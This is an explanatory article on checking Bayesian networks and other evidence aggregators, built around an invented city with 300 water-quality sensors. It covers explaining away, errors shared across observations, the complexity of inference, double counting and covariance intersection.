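# Checking probabilistic networks that combine hundreds of noisy observations

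## What the network does and what can be wrong with it

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities in which each quantity has a table of probabilities given the quantities that point to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in 1985. Doctors have since used these networks to diagnose disease, engineers to estimate the reliability of machines, and geneticists to work out where genes sit on a chromosome. In each case, the network combines many observations, few of which are conclusive alone, into one probability.

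Other systems do the same job by different methods, such as a formula that adds up points or a trained neural network. Here, an aggregator is any system that combines many observations into one probability. That probability is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the observations. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to rely on it. Usually the reviewer did not build the aggregator and has no time to trace hundreds of observations through it by hand. Which checks are useful depends on how the aggregator produces the posterior, because it can go wrong in several quite different ways.

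### Nodes, arrows and tables

An invented network has three nodes. Node D stands for a sudden drop in chlorine at a water utility's monitoring station. Contamination (C) can cause a drop, and so can a valve switch (V), which sends water from a different source past the station. Arrows therefore run from C to D and from V to D. Leaving out an arrow between C and V means assuming that operators switch valves no more often on contaminated days than on clean ones.

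Nothing points to C or V, so each needs only one number. Let contamination have probability 0.001 and a valve switch 0.05. The table for D needs a row for every combination of its causes:

| Contamination | Valve switch | Probability of a chlorine drop |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | no | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | 0.99 |

These six numbers fix the probability of every possible state of affairs. The rule, for any network whose arrows never lead round in a circle, is

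P(x1, ..., xn) = product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi)

where the parents of a node are the nodes that point to it. Here that gives P(C, V, D) = P(C) × P(V) × P(D | C, V). The probability of contamination with no valve switch and a chlorine drop is 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.000855.

Multiplying the tables is valid only because the arrows missing from the graph represent independence assumptions. Darwiche (2010) explains in *Bayesian Networks*, a review for computer scientists, that the tables alone do not determine a single distribution. The graph adds the constraint that each quantity, once its parents are known, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. The most important special case for combining evidence is conditional independence between two observations, which means that once the hypothesis is known, one carries no further information about the other.

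A full table for one hypothesis and 300 yes-or-no sensors would need about 4 × 10^90 numbers, but a network whose only arrows run from the hypothesis to each sensor needs 601.

Darwiche adds that people who build a network by hand rarely think about independence. They think about causes and draw an arrow for each direct one, and he holds that people are quite good at this. That may be true when the system is small and familiar, but the finished graph doesn't show a reviewer which causes the builders missed. Builders can also derive a network from an engineering design or learn it from data, and the design or the data may leave out causes too.

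### Explaining away

Suppose the chlorine drops. Given the table, this raises the probability of contamination from 0.001 to about 0.016. The reviewer then finds in the maintenance log that an operator switched a valve ten minutes earlier, and the probability falls to about 0.0011. If the log had recorded no switch, the probability would have risen to about 0.083.

This is called explaining away. C and V were independent until we observed the drop in chlorine, but given the drop, learning V makes C less likely. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) defines explaining away by this inequality, P(C | D) > P(C | D, V). Its everyday example is a university that selects on both ability and wealth. If we learn that a student there has rich parents, we lower our estimate of the student's ability a little, even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the general population.

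Water utilities routinely need this inference. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested five programs that look for unusual water quality in data from monitoring stations. *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013), EPA's report on the test, sorts the false alerts by cause. Excluding one very noisy station, 46% of the false alerts from a program called CANARY came from normal variability, which is mostly caused by ordinary pumping and valve changes. If the data showed an operational change just before the water changed, the project team automatically classed the alert as invalid. This rule is a cruder version of the calculation above, because it rejects the alert outright where the calculation gives a probability of 0.0011.

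The effect can also run the other way. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of smoke from combustion, which needs both flammable material and an ignition source. After seeing smoke, someone who finds the flammable material should think an ignition source more likely. The graph has the same shape in both cases, with two arrows into one node. The direction of the effect depends only on the numbers in the table, so a reviewer cannot predict the network's behaviour from the graph alone.

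### Adding up weak evidence

When observations are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, the work reduces to multiplication. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Odds are the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite, and

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × ...

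*The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, calculates the odds that a man died of heart failure. It assumes that one man in five dies this way, though Turing admitted that his facts were probably very inaccurate. The man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. These observations have likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10, which multiply to 64. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 64 gives posterior odds of 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

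Multiplying thousands of factors is tedious, so Turing took their logarithms and added them instead. The log-odds of a hypothesis is the natural logarithm of its odds, and a log-odds of zero means even chances. Each independent observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which can be positive or negative.

The example from here on is an invented city water supply with 300 sensors. The prior odds of contamination are 1 to 1,000. Each sensor alarms with probability 0.6 if the water is contaminated and 0.5 if it is not. This morning, 190 sensors alarmed and 110 did not.

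No utility would buy such a sensor. A device that goes off on half of all clean days is barely better than a coin, and the numbers are that weak on purpose, so that the conclusion rests on the crowd of readings and on no one of them. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A silence has 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The evidence is therefore

190 × ln 1.2 + 110 × ln 0.8 = 34.641 − 24.546 = 10.10

and the prior contributes ln(1/1,000) = −6.91. The sum is 3.19, which is odds of about 24 to 1 and a posterior of 0.96.

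A silence counts for slightly more than an alarm, 0.22 against 0.18, so 165 alarms out of 300 would have left the odds almost unchanged. The 25 alarms beyond that account for the whole rise from one in a thousand to 96%.

### Exact and approximate inference

The water calculation is exact inference, so apart from rounding, 0.96 is the number that the graph and the tables imply. The calculation was easy because contamination was the only unseen quantity. If there were also unseen valves, pumps and weather, each affecting many sensors, the algorithm would have to account for all their combinations, and the computation could become impractical as the graph became more densely connected.

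Approximate inference takes less computation than exact inference but doesn't guarantee the exact answer. One method simulates many mornings from the network's probability tables, weights each by how well it matches the real readings, and calculates the weighted share with contaminated water. Another, loopy belief propagation, passes numerical summaries between neighbouring nodes until the summaries stop changing. This gives exact answers on a graph without loops, but on a graph with loops it may settle on a wrong answer or never settle.

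NET-VISA, a program that helps monitor the treaty banning nuclear tests, separates its model from its search. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a probabilistic model that scores any proposed set of seismic events and a heuristic algorithm that searches for the set with the highest score. If such a program misses an earthquake, either the model gave the true explanation a low score or the search never reached it. More computing time might fix a failed search, but it will not correct the model's scores.

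### Five meanings of "correct"

A reviewer who asks whether the 0.96 is correct may be asking any of five things:

1. Are the observations true?
2. Is the structure right?
3. Are the probabilities right?
4. Does the calculation follow from them?
5. Does the output answer the question being decided?

Observations fail in dull ways. With the noisy station again left out, EPA put 36% of CANARY's false alerts down to sensor problems, such as exhausted reagents or a blocked flow, and another 5% to failed communications. A dead data line often repeats its last value for hours. In the invented city that would enter the sum as an honest silence. (The agency had picked difficult stations, so these shares are no guide to an ordinary utility.)

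The network's structure includes which arrows are present or missing, such as those missing between the 300 sensors, and the list of hypotheses and states. That list can be incomplete. Turing imagined three enciphered messages, each with V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed a prior of one in five million that this was a fixed rule of the cipher, and reached odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He then called the argument "to some extent fallacious", because it allowed only a permanent rule or pure chance. The rule might have held for one day only, or VG might have stood for a common pair of letters such as TH. The water calculation has the same defect, since it compares contaminated water only with ordinary clean water. If a bad software update to the sensors caused the 190 alarms, the calculation would wrongly count them as evidence of contamination.

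A node can also lack a state it needs. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, warn against a node whose only states are "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which has no place for exactly twelve. They treat dividing continuous quantities into states as a separate source of doubt, because it discards information. Each sensor in the invented city already discards information this way when it reduces a chlorine reading to alarm or no alarm.

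The probabilities are the 0.6, the 0.5 and the 1 in 1,000, which somebody either measured or guessed. Pitchforth and Mengersen, who built a network of passenger processing at Australian airports from the opinions of officials, point out that a common test is to ask the same experts whether the finished model looks right. This test is weak because experts seldom disagree with their own earlier opinions. Pitchforth and Mengersen prefer to reserve a second group of experts, who had no part in building the model, for the test. This is better, though two groups trained in the same trade could well share the same wrong idea.

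Calculating the posterior exactly does not correct wrong assumptions. If the network assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.5 and the true rate is different, a posterior computed to twenty decimal places still reflects that error. Two errors may also cancel and leave a sensible posterior for one set of readings, then fail to cancel when the readings change. Partly for this reason, Pitchforth and Mengersen define validity in terms of the mechanism as well as the output, and treat fit to data as only one part of it.

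Technical reviews seem most likely to skip the last meaning. The programs in the EPA trial produced a score at every time step, which the project team first called "event probability". The team renamed it "level of abnormality" because some scores were above 1. Such a score may be good for ranking alerts, but multiplying it by the cost of a poisoning would not give a valid expected cost. Even a real probability may be the probability of the wrong event. The programs looked for unusual water, which a burst main can cause as well as a poisoning.

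NET-VISA searches for the single most probable explanation, but a user may need the probability of a hypothesis that covers several explanations. Suppose that in a more detailed version of the invented city, contamination could have entered at any one of ten points, each with a posterior probability of 0.07, while clean water has a probability of 0.30. The most probable single explanation is that the water is clean, even though the probability that it is contaminated is 0.70. Only the probability of contamination is useful to an official deciding whether to close the supply.

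### Separate and shared errors

An error of any of these kinds can be separate, affecting only one observation or step, or shared, meaning that it is in an assumption or number that affects many observations at once.

Suppose one sensor in the invented city sounded an alarm when it should have stayed silent. Correcting it lowers the log-odds sum by 0.18 plus 0.22, or about 0.41 using unrounded values, and the posterior falls from 0.96 to 0.94. That difference wouldn't change anyone's decision. An error in the false-alarm figure of 0.5 could matter much more, because that figure enters the sum 300 times.

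Suppose the contribution of each of the 300 readings to the log-odds is off by 0.01. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, most of them cancel. The total is then typically off by about 0.17 (0.01 times the square root of 300), and the posterior stays close to 0.96. If one shared mistake made every contribution 0.01 too high, the total is 3.00 too high. The true log-odds is then 0.19, and the posterior should have been 0.55.

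Installing more sensors would not help with an error they all share. As readings accumulate, independent errors shrink relative to the total evidence, but a shared error grows in proportion to it. A city with 3,000 such sensors would therefore get a far more confident posterior, even though the same proportion of its evidence would be wrong.

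## Why nobody can check it step by step

In practice, a reviewer who distrusts the 0.96 can't confirm it by checking every step of the calculation, even though the invented city has only 300 readings and each adds one number to a sum. The work takes too long, many steps have no meaning on their own, errors too small to notice add up, and the reviewer makes mistakes too.

### The time it takes

Suppose the reviewer spends two minutes on each reading, enough to look at the sensor's recent record and check whether it was working. The 300 readings would then take 10 hours. Ten reviewers could finish in one hour, so the city could solve the problem by hiring people if it only needed to know whether each reading is sound.

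But the sum also assumes that the readings are conditionally independent, and a reviewer cannot judge that by looking at one sensor at a time. Two sensors on the same pipe may go wrong together while each looks normal by itself. With 300 sensors, there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Checking them at one minute per pair would take about 750 hours, or nearly nineteen working weeks.

Checking every pair is still not enough, because three sensors can be independent two at a time and dependent as a set. Suppose two sensors alarm independently, each with probability one half, and a third alarms exactly when one of them does and the other doesn't. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. The city's sensors form 4,455,100 sets of three, and checking them at one minute each would take more than eight years of nonstop work.

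The utility could save much of this work by reviewing the pairs once, before the system goes into use, instead of every morning. But the review goes out of date whenever somebody replaces a sensor or reroutes a pipe. A single new sensor requires reviewing 299 pairs again, which takes another five hours.

Real aggregators can be much larger. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, a late-1990s paper by Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), describes a network for medical diagnosis with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. The network assumes that the diseases are independent of one another before anyone examines the patient. Checking that assumption alone for all 179,700 pairs of diseases would take about 3,000 hours at the same rate.

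### Weights that depend on other observations

The hours would matter less if the reviewer could judge each step by itself, but explaining away often prevents this. In the three-node network of contamination, valve switch and chlorine drop, the drop has a likelihood ratio for contamination of 0.9045/0.0545, or about 16.6, if nobody knows whether the valve was switched. If the maintenance log records a switch, the ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If the log records no switch, it is 0.90/0.01 = 90. So the reviewer has to check the log before judging whether the network gave the drop the right weight.

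Operators switch valves equally often on clean and contaminated days, so a logged valve switch has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 on its own, and a reviewer checking observations one at a time would dismiss it as irrelevant. If the reviewer has already accounted for the drop in chlorine, the same entry cuts the odds of contamination by a factor of about 15. Both figures are correct, and which one applies depends only on the order in which the reviewer takes the two observations.

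The 300 sensors in the city have fixed weights only because the builders assumed that they are conditionally independent. QMR-DT has no such luxury, since most findings have many possible causes. Its rule for the probability that a finding is absent is

P(finding absent) = (1 − q0) × product over the diseases present of (1 − qj)

where qj is the chance that disease j alone would produce the finding, and q0 is the chance that something outside the network would. An absent finding is easy to handle. Its probability is a product with one factor for each disease, so the program can update each disease separately. The probability of a finding that is present is 1 minus that product, which ties all its possible causes together through explaining away.

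To combine m findings that are present, the program has to multiply out m such expressions, which gives 2^m terms. Jaakkola and Jordan used a set of difficult diagnostic cases with a median of 36 present findings, which gives about 69 billion terms. Half of these terms have a minus sign, so they cannot be probabilities, and no doctor could judge whether any one of them is right.

### Tables that answer no question

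Good algorithms avoid listing every term, but their shortcuts are not much easier to read. A common one, variable elimination, removes the unseen quantities one at a time. For each one, the program multiplies together every table that includes it, then sums the result over the quantity's states. This leaves a new table covering the other quantities in those tables.

In the three-node network, removing the valve leaves a table with two entries, the probability of a chlorine drop if the water is clean (0.0545) and if it is contaminated (0.9045). A person can judge whether these are plausible. In *Solution to part (h)*, the answer to a teaching exercise, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1999) also read all six intermediate tables of a small network as conditional probabilities. Their network has at most one path between any two nodes.

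In general, it is hard to tell what an intermediate table means. Ahmed's *Graphical and semantic extensions of variable elimination in Bayesian Networks* criticizes variable elimination because its intermediate distributions have "no clear semantics", and proposes a variant to give them clear meanings. Other procedures work out which conditional probability a given table represents. They are useful to a programmer looking for a bug, but they don't help a reviewer much if the table involves twenty variables at once.

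How large the tables get depends on the treewidth of the graph, a measure of how far it is from a tree. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, define it in steps:

1. Link every two nodes that point to the same node, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of more than three nodes has a shortcut across it.
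3. Find the largest group of nodes in which every node has a link to every other, and subtract one from its size.

The treewidth is the smallest number that any choice of links in the second step can give. It is 1 for the city's 300 sensors and 2 for the three-node network. A single node with twenty parents raises it to 20.

*Error-Correcting and Verifiable Parallel Inference in Graphical Models* (Karimi, Kaski and Koivisto, 2020) gives the computation needed for exact inference as proportional to D^(w+1), where w is the treewidth and D is the largest number of states of any quantity. If every quantity is yes-or-no and the treewidth is 20, the tables have up to 2^21 entries, or about 2 million. In a version of the city with unseen valves and pumps, one entry might be for valve 4 open, pump 9 off, tank 2 low and eighteen further conditions. Nobody deciding whether to close the supply would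 ask about that combination. Reading a table of 2^21 entries at one entry per second would take about 24 days without a break.

### How small errors add up

Even a reviewer with unlimited time has to decide how exact each step must be. Suppose the reviewer accepts any log likelihood ratio within 0.05 of the truth, which is a strict standard for human judgement. If a sensor's false-alarm rate is 0.526 instead of 0.5, an alarm's contribution is off by 0.05. Telling those two rates apart with any confidence would take about four years of daily records.

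If the 300 errors are independent, their typical total is 0.05 × √300, or 0.87. The log-odds in the city were 3.19, so an error of that size leaves the posterior somewhere between 0.91 and 0.98. If the errors are fully shared, the total is 0.05 × 300 = 15. Most real cases probably lie between the two. When every two errors have the same correlation r, the typical total is

0.05 × √(300 × (1 + 299r))

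| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 15 |

A reviewer comparing two sensors by eye would probably not notice a correlation as weak as 0.1, but it is enough to make the typical error larger than the log-odds.

All 300 contributions could be wrong by 0.05 in the same direction if the sensors alarm more often in any water than the builders believed. Suppose the probability of an alarm is 0.628 when the water is clean and 0.717 when it is contaminated. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 1.14 instead of 1.2, and that of a silence is 0.76 instead of 0.8. Both changes are small, but the log-odds fall from 3.19 to −11.8, and the probability of contamination falls from 0.96 to less than 1 in 100,000. At these alarm rates, clean water would produce about 190 alarms out of 300.

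Other shared mistakes have a smaller effect. If the only mistake is that the false-alarm rate is 0.526 instead of 0.5, each alarm becomes weaker evidence for contamination, but each silence also becomes weaker evidence against it. These effects partly cancel, so the log-odds fall by about 3.8, which is a quarter of the worst case but still enough to bring the posterior below one half.

### A reviewer who is right 99% of the time

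Suppose that a reviewer judges each step correctly 99% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The probability of judging all 300 steps correctly is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the reviewer makes three mistakes on average. To have a 95% chance of making none, the reviewer would have to average only one mistake in almost 6,000 steps. At 99% accuracy, checking the 44,850 pairs would produce about 450 mistakes.

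The errors that such a reviewer reports need checking too. If 3 of the 300 steps are wrong, the reviewer will probably find all 3, but will also object to about 3 of the 297 sound ones. Somebody then has to recheck all of the objections to find out which are justified.

A second reviewer helps a lot if the two make their mistakes independently. Both then misjudge the same step only once in 10,000 times, so there is a 97% chance that, for every step, at least one of them is right. They will disagree on about six steps, which a third person can check. This works well against lapses of attention but does little about a false belief that both reviewers share.

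The decision doesn't require getting all 300 steps right. Correcting three false alarms in the city would still leave the posterior at 0.88. A more serious problem is that step-by-step review is best at finding separate errors, most of which don't matter. An error shared across steps can be small enough to pass at every one, so an argument can be unsound even though nobody can point to the step where it fails.

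### What the complexity results prove

Densely connected networks are also hard for computers. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if given a solution. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

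Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that Cooper's result holds because a network can encode a logical puzzle called satisfiability, which is to find out whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. Kwisthout shows the construction for the formula "neither x1 nor x2, and not x3" in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability 1/2, and each logical connective becomes a node whose table copies its truth table. The last node stands for the whole formula and is true with probability k/2^n, where n is the number of variables and k is the number of choices that satisfy the formula. Only one of the eight choices satisfies this formula, so the probability is 1/8. A program that could always calculate this probability quickly could also solve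 every satisfiability problem quickly, by checking whether the probability is above zero.

An approximate answer would be enough to decide whether to close a water supply, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is NP-hard too. Unless every problem in NP has a fast method, no fast algorithm can guarantee a posterior within a fixed error below 1/2 on every network. This is a strong result because always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Kwisthout points out that their proof needs only one observed node, in a network where no node has more than three parents. According to Huggins, the same limit applies, under a similar assumption, to algorithms that use random numbers and are right only with high probability.

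A small addition to the formula network shows why a rough answer can be as hard to compute as an exact one. We add a rare event with probability 1/4^n and a node that is true if either the formula or the rare event is true, and we observe that this node is true. If the formula has no solution, the rare event must have happened, so the posterior probability of the formula is 0. If the formula has at least one solution, its prior probability is at least 1/2^n, which is much larger than 1/4^n, so the posterior is close to 1. With the three variables above, it is already 0.90. An estimate within 0.4 of the true posterior is therefore enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

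The difficulty comes from the observations. Without them, Kwisthout notes, a program can estimate a probability to within a fixed error by simulating the network many times and counting. The simplest way to account for observations is to discard every simulation that doesn't match them. In the city, fewer than one simulated morning in 10^88 would match this morning's 300 readings exactly, so that method is hopeless, even though the exact answer takes only 300 additions.

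More advanced sampling methods often do better, but they can have the same problem. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, warn that two popular methods need very many trials when the evidence is rare or includes many observed nodes. That warning is relevant to anyone reviewing an aggregator with hundreds of observations.

### When inference is fast

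These theorems are about algorithms that must handle every possible network, so a particular network may still be easy, and many are. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit and no quantity has too many states, the time for exact inference grows only in proportion to the size of the network. If the city installed 3,000 sensors of the same kind, inference would take about ten times as long, which is still almost no time. Kwisthout and colleagues report that engineers know this well and follow a rule of thumb of giving each node few parents.

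They also proved a partial converse. If satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast on those of large treewidth. The theorem doesn't rule out fast methods for special cases. Darwiche's *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation* describes a method that can be efficient despite very large treewidth when some quantities are exact functions of others.

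Limiting the probabilities can also make inference easier. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that sampling is fast if no probability in the tables changes by more than a limited factor when the parents change. Huggins calls this condition important and natural, and concludes that inference is hard because of near-certainties. The city's tables meet the condition easily, since their largest such factor is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. But Kwisthout also includes a limit on the number of observed nodes, which Huggins leaves out. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard again. An aggregator that combines hundreds of observations may exceed the limit, so the 1997 result may not apply to it.

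In the difficult cases for QMR-DT, a real system, the largest group of fully linked nodes had a median size of 151.5, which rules out the general exact algorithms. A special algorithm uses the formula for absent findings given above, but Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would take an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the day. They put the practical limit at roughly 20 present findings. Each extra present finding doubles the number of terms, so a computer 10,000 times faster could handle only about 13 more. That raises the limit to about 33, still below the median case's 36.

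Yet Jaakkola and Jordan don't accept that approximate inference is as hopeless as exact inference. They compare it to the mechanics of solids and fluids, where engineers rarely have exact solutions but approximate methods often work well. They also cite a sampling method that gave reasonably accurate answers in reasonable time for two of the difficult cases. Two cases are not many, but the general point seems right, because a hardness theorem is about the worst network anyone could construct, and people don't design diagnostic networks to be hard.

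The kind of guarantee that comes with an approximate posterior therefore matters to the reviewer. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook section, distinguishes methods that return an interval certain to contain the exact answer, methods that keep the error small with a stated probability, and methods that only make a best effort. With a best-effort method on a network like QMR-DT, the reviewer has no exact answer to compare the posterior with and no bound on the error. The reviewer can only look at how the method performed on cases where someone did obtain the exact answer, and these are usually easier.

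### What a computer can check

The invented city's network has a treewidth of 1, so a computer can redo the whole sum at once. For this network, it may therefore seem irrelevant that a reviewer would need hours and make a mistake in every hundredth step.

Nobody needs to spend ten hours checking the arithmetic step by step, because a second program, written by someone else, can confirm that the readings and the probabilities give 0.96. For some larger networks, the program can produce extra output, called a certificate, that lets a checker confirm the result with much less work than it took to produce.

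But the second program starts from the same inputs and assumptions as the first, so it would still confirm the sum if somebody had mistyped the false-alarm rate. Somebody has to check the inputs and assumptions separately.

If the city has records from several years of clean mornings, a program can estimate every sensor's false-alarm rate and compare all 44,850 pairs in seconds, so nobody has to spend the 750 hours on clean water. But if the city has never had contaminated water, the 0.6 and the claim that the sensors respond to contamination independently must come from laboratory tests, other cities or an expert's guess. Someone who knows both the laboratory and the pipes then has to judge, possibly while people are drinking the water, whether the laboratory results are a fair guide to how the sensors behave in the pipes.

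## Checking the observations and whether they are independent

If some of the city's 300 readings are copies of others, or if one fault can set off several sensors, the sum counts the same evidence more than once and the posterior is too confident. A reviewer can look for this in four steps:

1. Trace each observation to its source.
2. Look for copies, and for causes that several observations share.
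3. Use past data to test the independence that the network assumes.
4. Recompute the posterior with the dependence included.

The second step comes before the third because a test is far more sensitive when the reviewer already suspects which observations belong together.

### From the reading back to the instrument

Tracing a reading means finding out which device took it, when, and what software and relays it passed through. The reviewer in the invented city may find that the 300 lines on the screen come from fewer than 300 devices. Two lines with the same device number and the same time are one observation, even if they arrived by different routes.

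Copies under different labels are harder to spot. Two independent sensors in the city agree on half of all clean mornings, so about 350 of the 44,850 pairs would agree on seven clean mornings in a row by chance. The raw chlorine values are much more useful than the alarms for finding copies. If two lines show the same value to the third decimal place all week, they almost certainly come from one sensor.

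Separate devices can also fail together. Suppose the city's records show that its sensors sit in 30 cabinets, ten in each, and that each cabinet has one power supply and one tank of reagent. Exhausted reagents caused some of CANARY's false alerts in the EPA trial, so a shared tank could plausibly cause several false alarms at once. Shared software versions and calibration dates are worth checking for the same reason. Similarly, if five residents complain of a smell but four are repeating what the fifth posted online, the network should count one complaint.

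### One report by several routes

Tracing gets much harder when the parts of a system exchange conclusions instead of raw readings. Suppose station A sends its estimate of the chlorine level to station B. B combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back, and A then combines that result with its original estimate. A has now counted its original reading twice. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, though it is more commonly called double counting.

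Lecture slides by Gustafsson and Hendeby use the smallest possible case of double counting, in which a program combines two estimates and then combines the result with the first estimate again. The usual rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If the original estimates have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the rule correctly gives the first combination a variance of 1/2. It gives the second combination a variance of 1/3, but the real variance is 5/9, so the second combination is less accurate than the first even though its stated variance is smaller. Once the first estimate has been included ten times, the stated variance is 0.09 and the real one is 0.83.

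A remedy is to send a record of the sources along with every estimate. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) proposes an algorithm that tracks the dependencies in a network without a central computer and replaces some of the records with bounds to limit the amount of data. Even this may not be practical in large networks. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a road network in which cars, pedestrians and ground stations all broadcast estimates of one another's positions. So much data moves in so many directions that it quickly becomes impossible to know which sensor contributed what. *A Unified Family-optimal Solution to Covariance Intersection Problems with Semidefinite Programming* (Pedroso, Heemels and Batista, 2026) gives the example of satellites avoiding debris, where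 understating an estimate's error could be dangerous.

### Combining estimates when nobody knows the correlation

Julier and Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 for this situation. For two estimates x1 and x2 of a single quantity, with variances P1 and P2, the rule is

1/P = w/P1 + (1 − w)/P2

x = P × (w × x1/P1 + (1 − w) × x2/P2)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that makes P as small as possible. If there are several quantities, such as the two coordinates of a position, P1 and P2 are covariance matrices and the divisions become matrix inversions. The rule for independent estimates is the same except that both weights are 1. Covariance intersection therefore allows the two estimates one full share of evidence between them, where the usual rule allows two.

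In return, the stated error is never too small, whatever the correlation. Forsling and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only if the errors stated for the original estimates are not too small either. In the loop between stations A and B, the rule gives a variance of 1 however many times A's estimate returns.

With covariance intersection, however, B's independent reading no longer improves the result, because for a single quantity the method just keeps the better of the two estimates, as Forsling and colleagues show for variances of 1 and 4. It does better when each estimate is more precise in a different direction. Suppose two stations in the city estimate where contamination entered the pipes. One has a variance of 1 north to south and 9 east to west, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. Overall, that is a large improvement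 on either station alone, but it is twice the 0.9 that independent estimates would justify.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter bound than covariance intersection when combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist. Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck consider covariance intersection too conservative for some uses and discuss a less conservative method in *Inverse Covariance Intersection*.

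Part of the correlation is usually known, and using that knowledge seems better than choosing a less cautious rule. Pedroso and colleagues split each error into a part whose correlations are known and a part for which only a limit on its size is known. They then calculate the weights with semidefinite programming, a standard kind of optimization with fast software available. Their solution is the best within one family of bounds, but a bound outside that family could be tighter.

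Partial knowledge of how the readings depend on each other matters for the city's sensors. A similar rule for log-odds would give the 300 readings weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the evidence shrinks from 10.10 to 0.03 and the posterior stays at its starting value of 0.001. If the reviewer has established that the cabinets are independent of one another, only the ten readings within each cabinet need weights that add up to 1. The evidence is then 1.01 and the posterior 0.003. To justify a higher posterior, the reviewer has to find out how strong the dependence within cabinets is.

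### Testing independence on past data

If past records are complete, ordinary significance tests can check conditional independence directly, as Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) note in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*. This is difficult because there are so many pairs of observations to test.

Suppose that two sensors in the same cabinet have a correlation of 0.1 and all other pairs are independent. Then 1,350 pairs are dependent and 43,500 are independent. With a year of clean mornings and the usual 5% threshold, testing every pair would flag about 650 of the dependent pairs and 2,175 of the independent ones. More than three quarters of the warnings would be false, and the test would miss about half of the dependent pairs.

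Counting alarms by cabinet works much better. If the sensors are independent, the number of alarms in a cabinet on a clean morning has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2.5. With a correlation of 0.1 between sensors, the variance rises to 4.75. One month of clean mornings gives 900 such counts, more than enough to tell the two cases apart. The citywide total can reveal a cause that affects every sensor, such as cold weather, because the total will vary more from day to day than it would if the sensors were independent.

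The reviewer has to run these tests separately for clean and contaminated mornings. Contamination makes all the sensors more likely to alarm, so mixing the two would make conditionally independent sensors look dependent. The records also can't reveal a new common cause. If a software update went out to all the sensors last night, last year's records can't show its effects, and only tracing will find it.

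### What 300 dependent readings are worth

When readings within a group have a correlation r, the variance of their total grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × r

Each sensor contributes its own variance, plus r times that variance for each of the other sensors in its group. For cabinets of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 readings are then worth 300/1.9, or about 158 independent ones. Dividing the evidence by 1.9 gives

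10.10/1.9 − 6.91 = −1.59

and the posterior falls from 0.96 to about 0.17.

| Correlation within a cabinet | Design effect | Effective number of readings | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 254 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 207 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.003 |

This calculation approximates the number of alarms as normally distributed and assumes the same correlation in clean and contaminated water. The exact answer depends on how errors are correlated among the sensors in a cabinet and on which cabinets the alarms came from. Under one common model, the beta-binomial, the posterior probability of contamination is about 0.11 if every cabinet had six or seven alarms. In both calculations, contamination is no longer the more likely explanation.

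A weaker correlation across the whole city would have an even larger effect. If every pair of the 300 sensors had a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect would be 3.99 and the posterior would be about 0.01.

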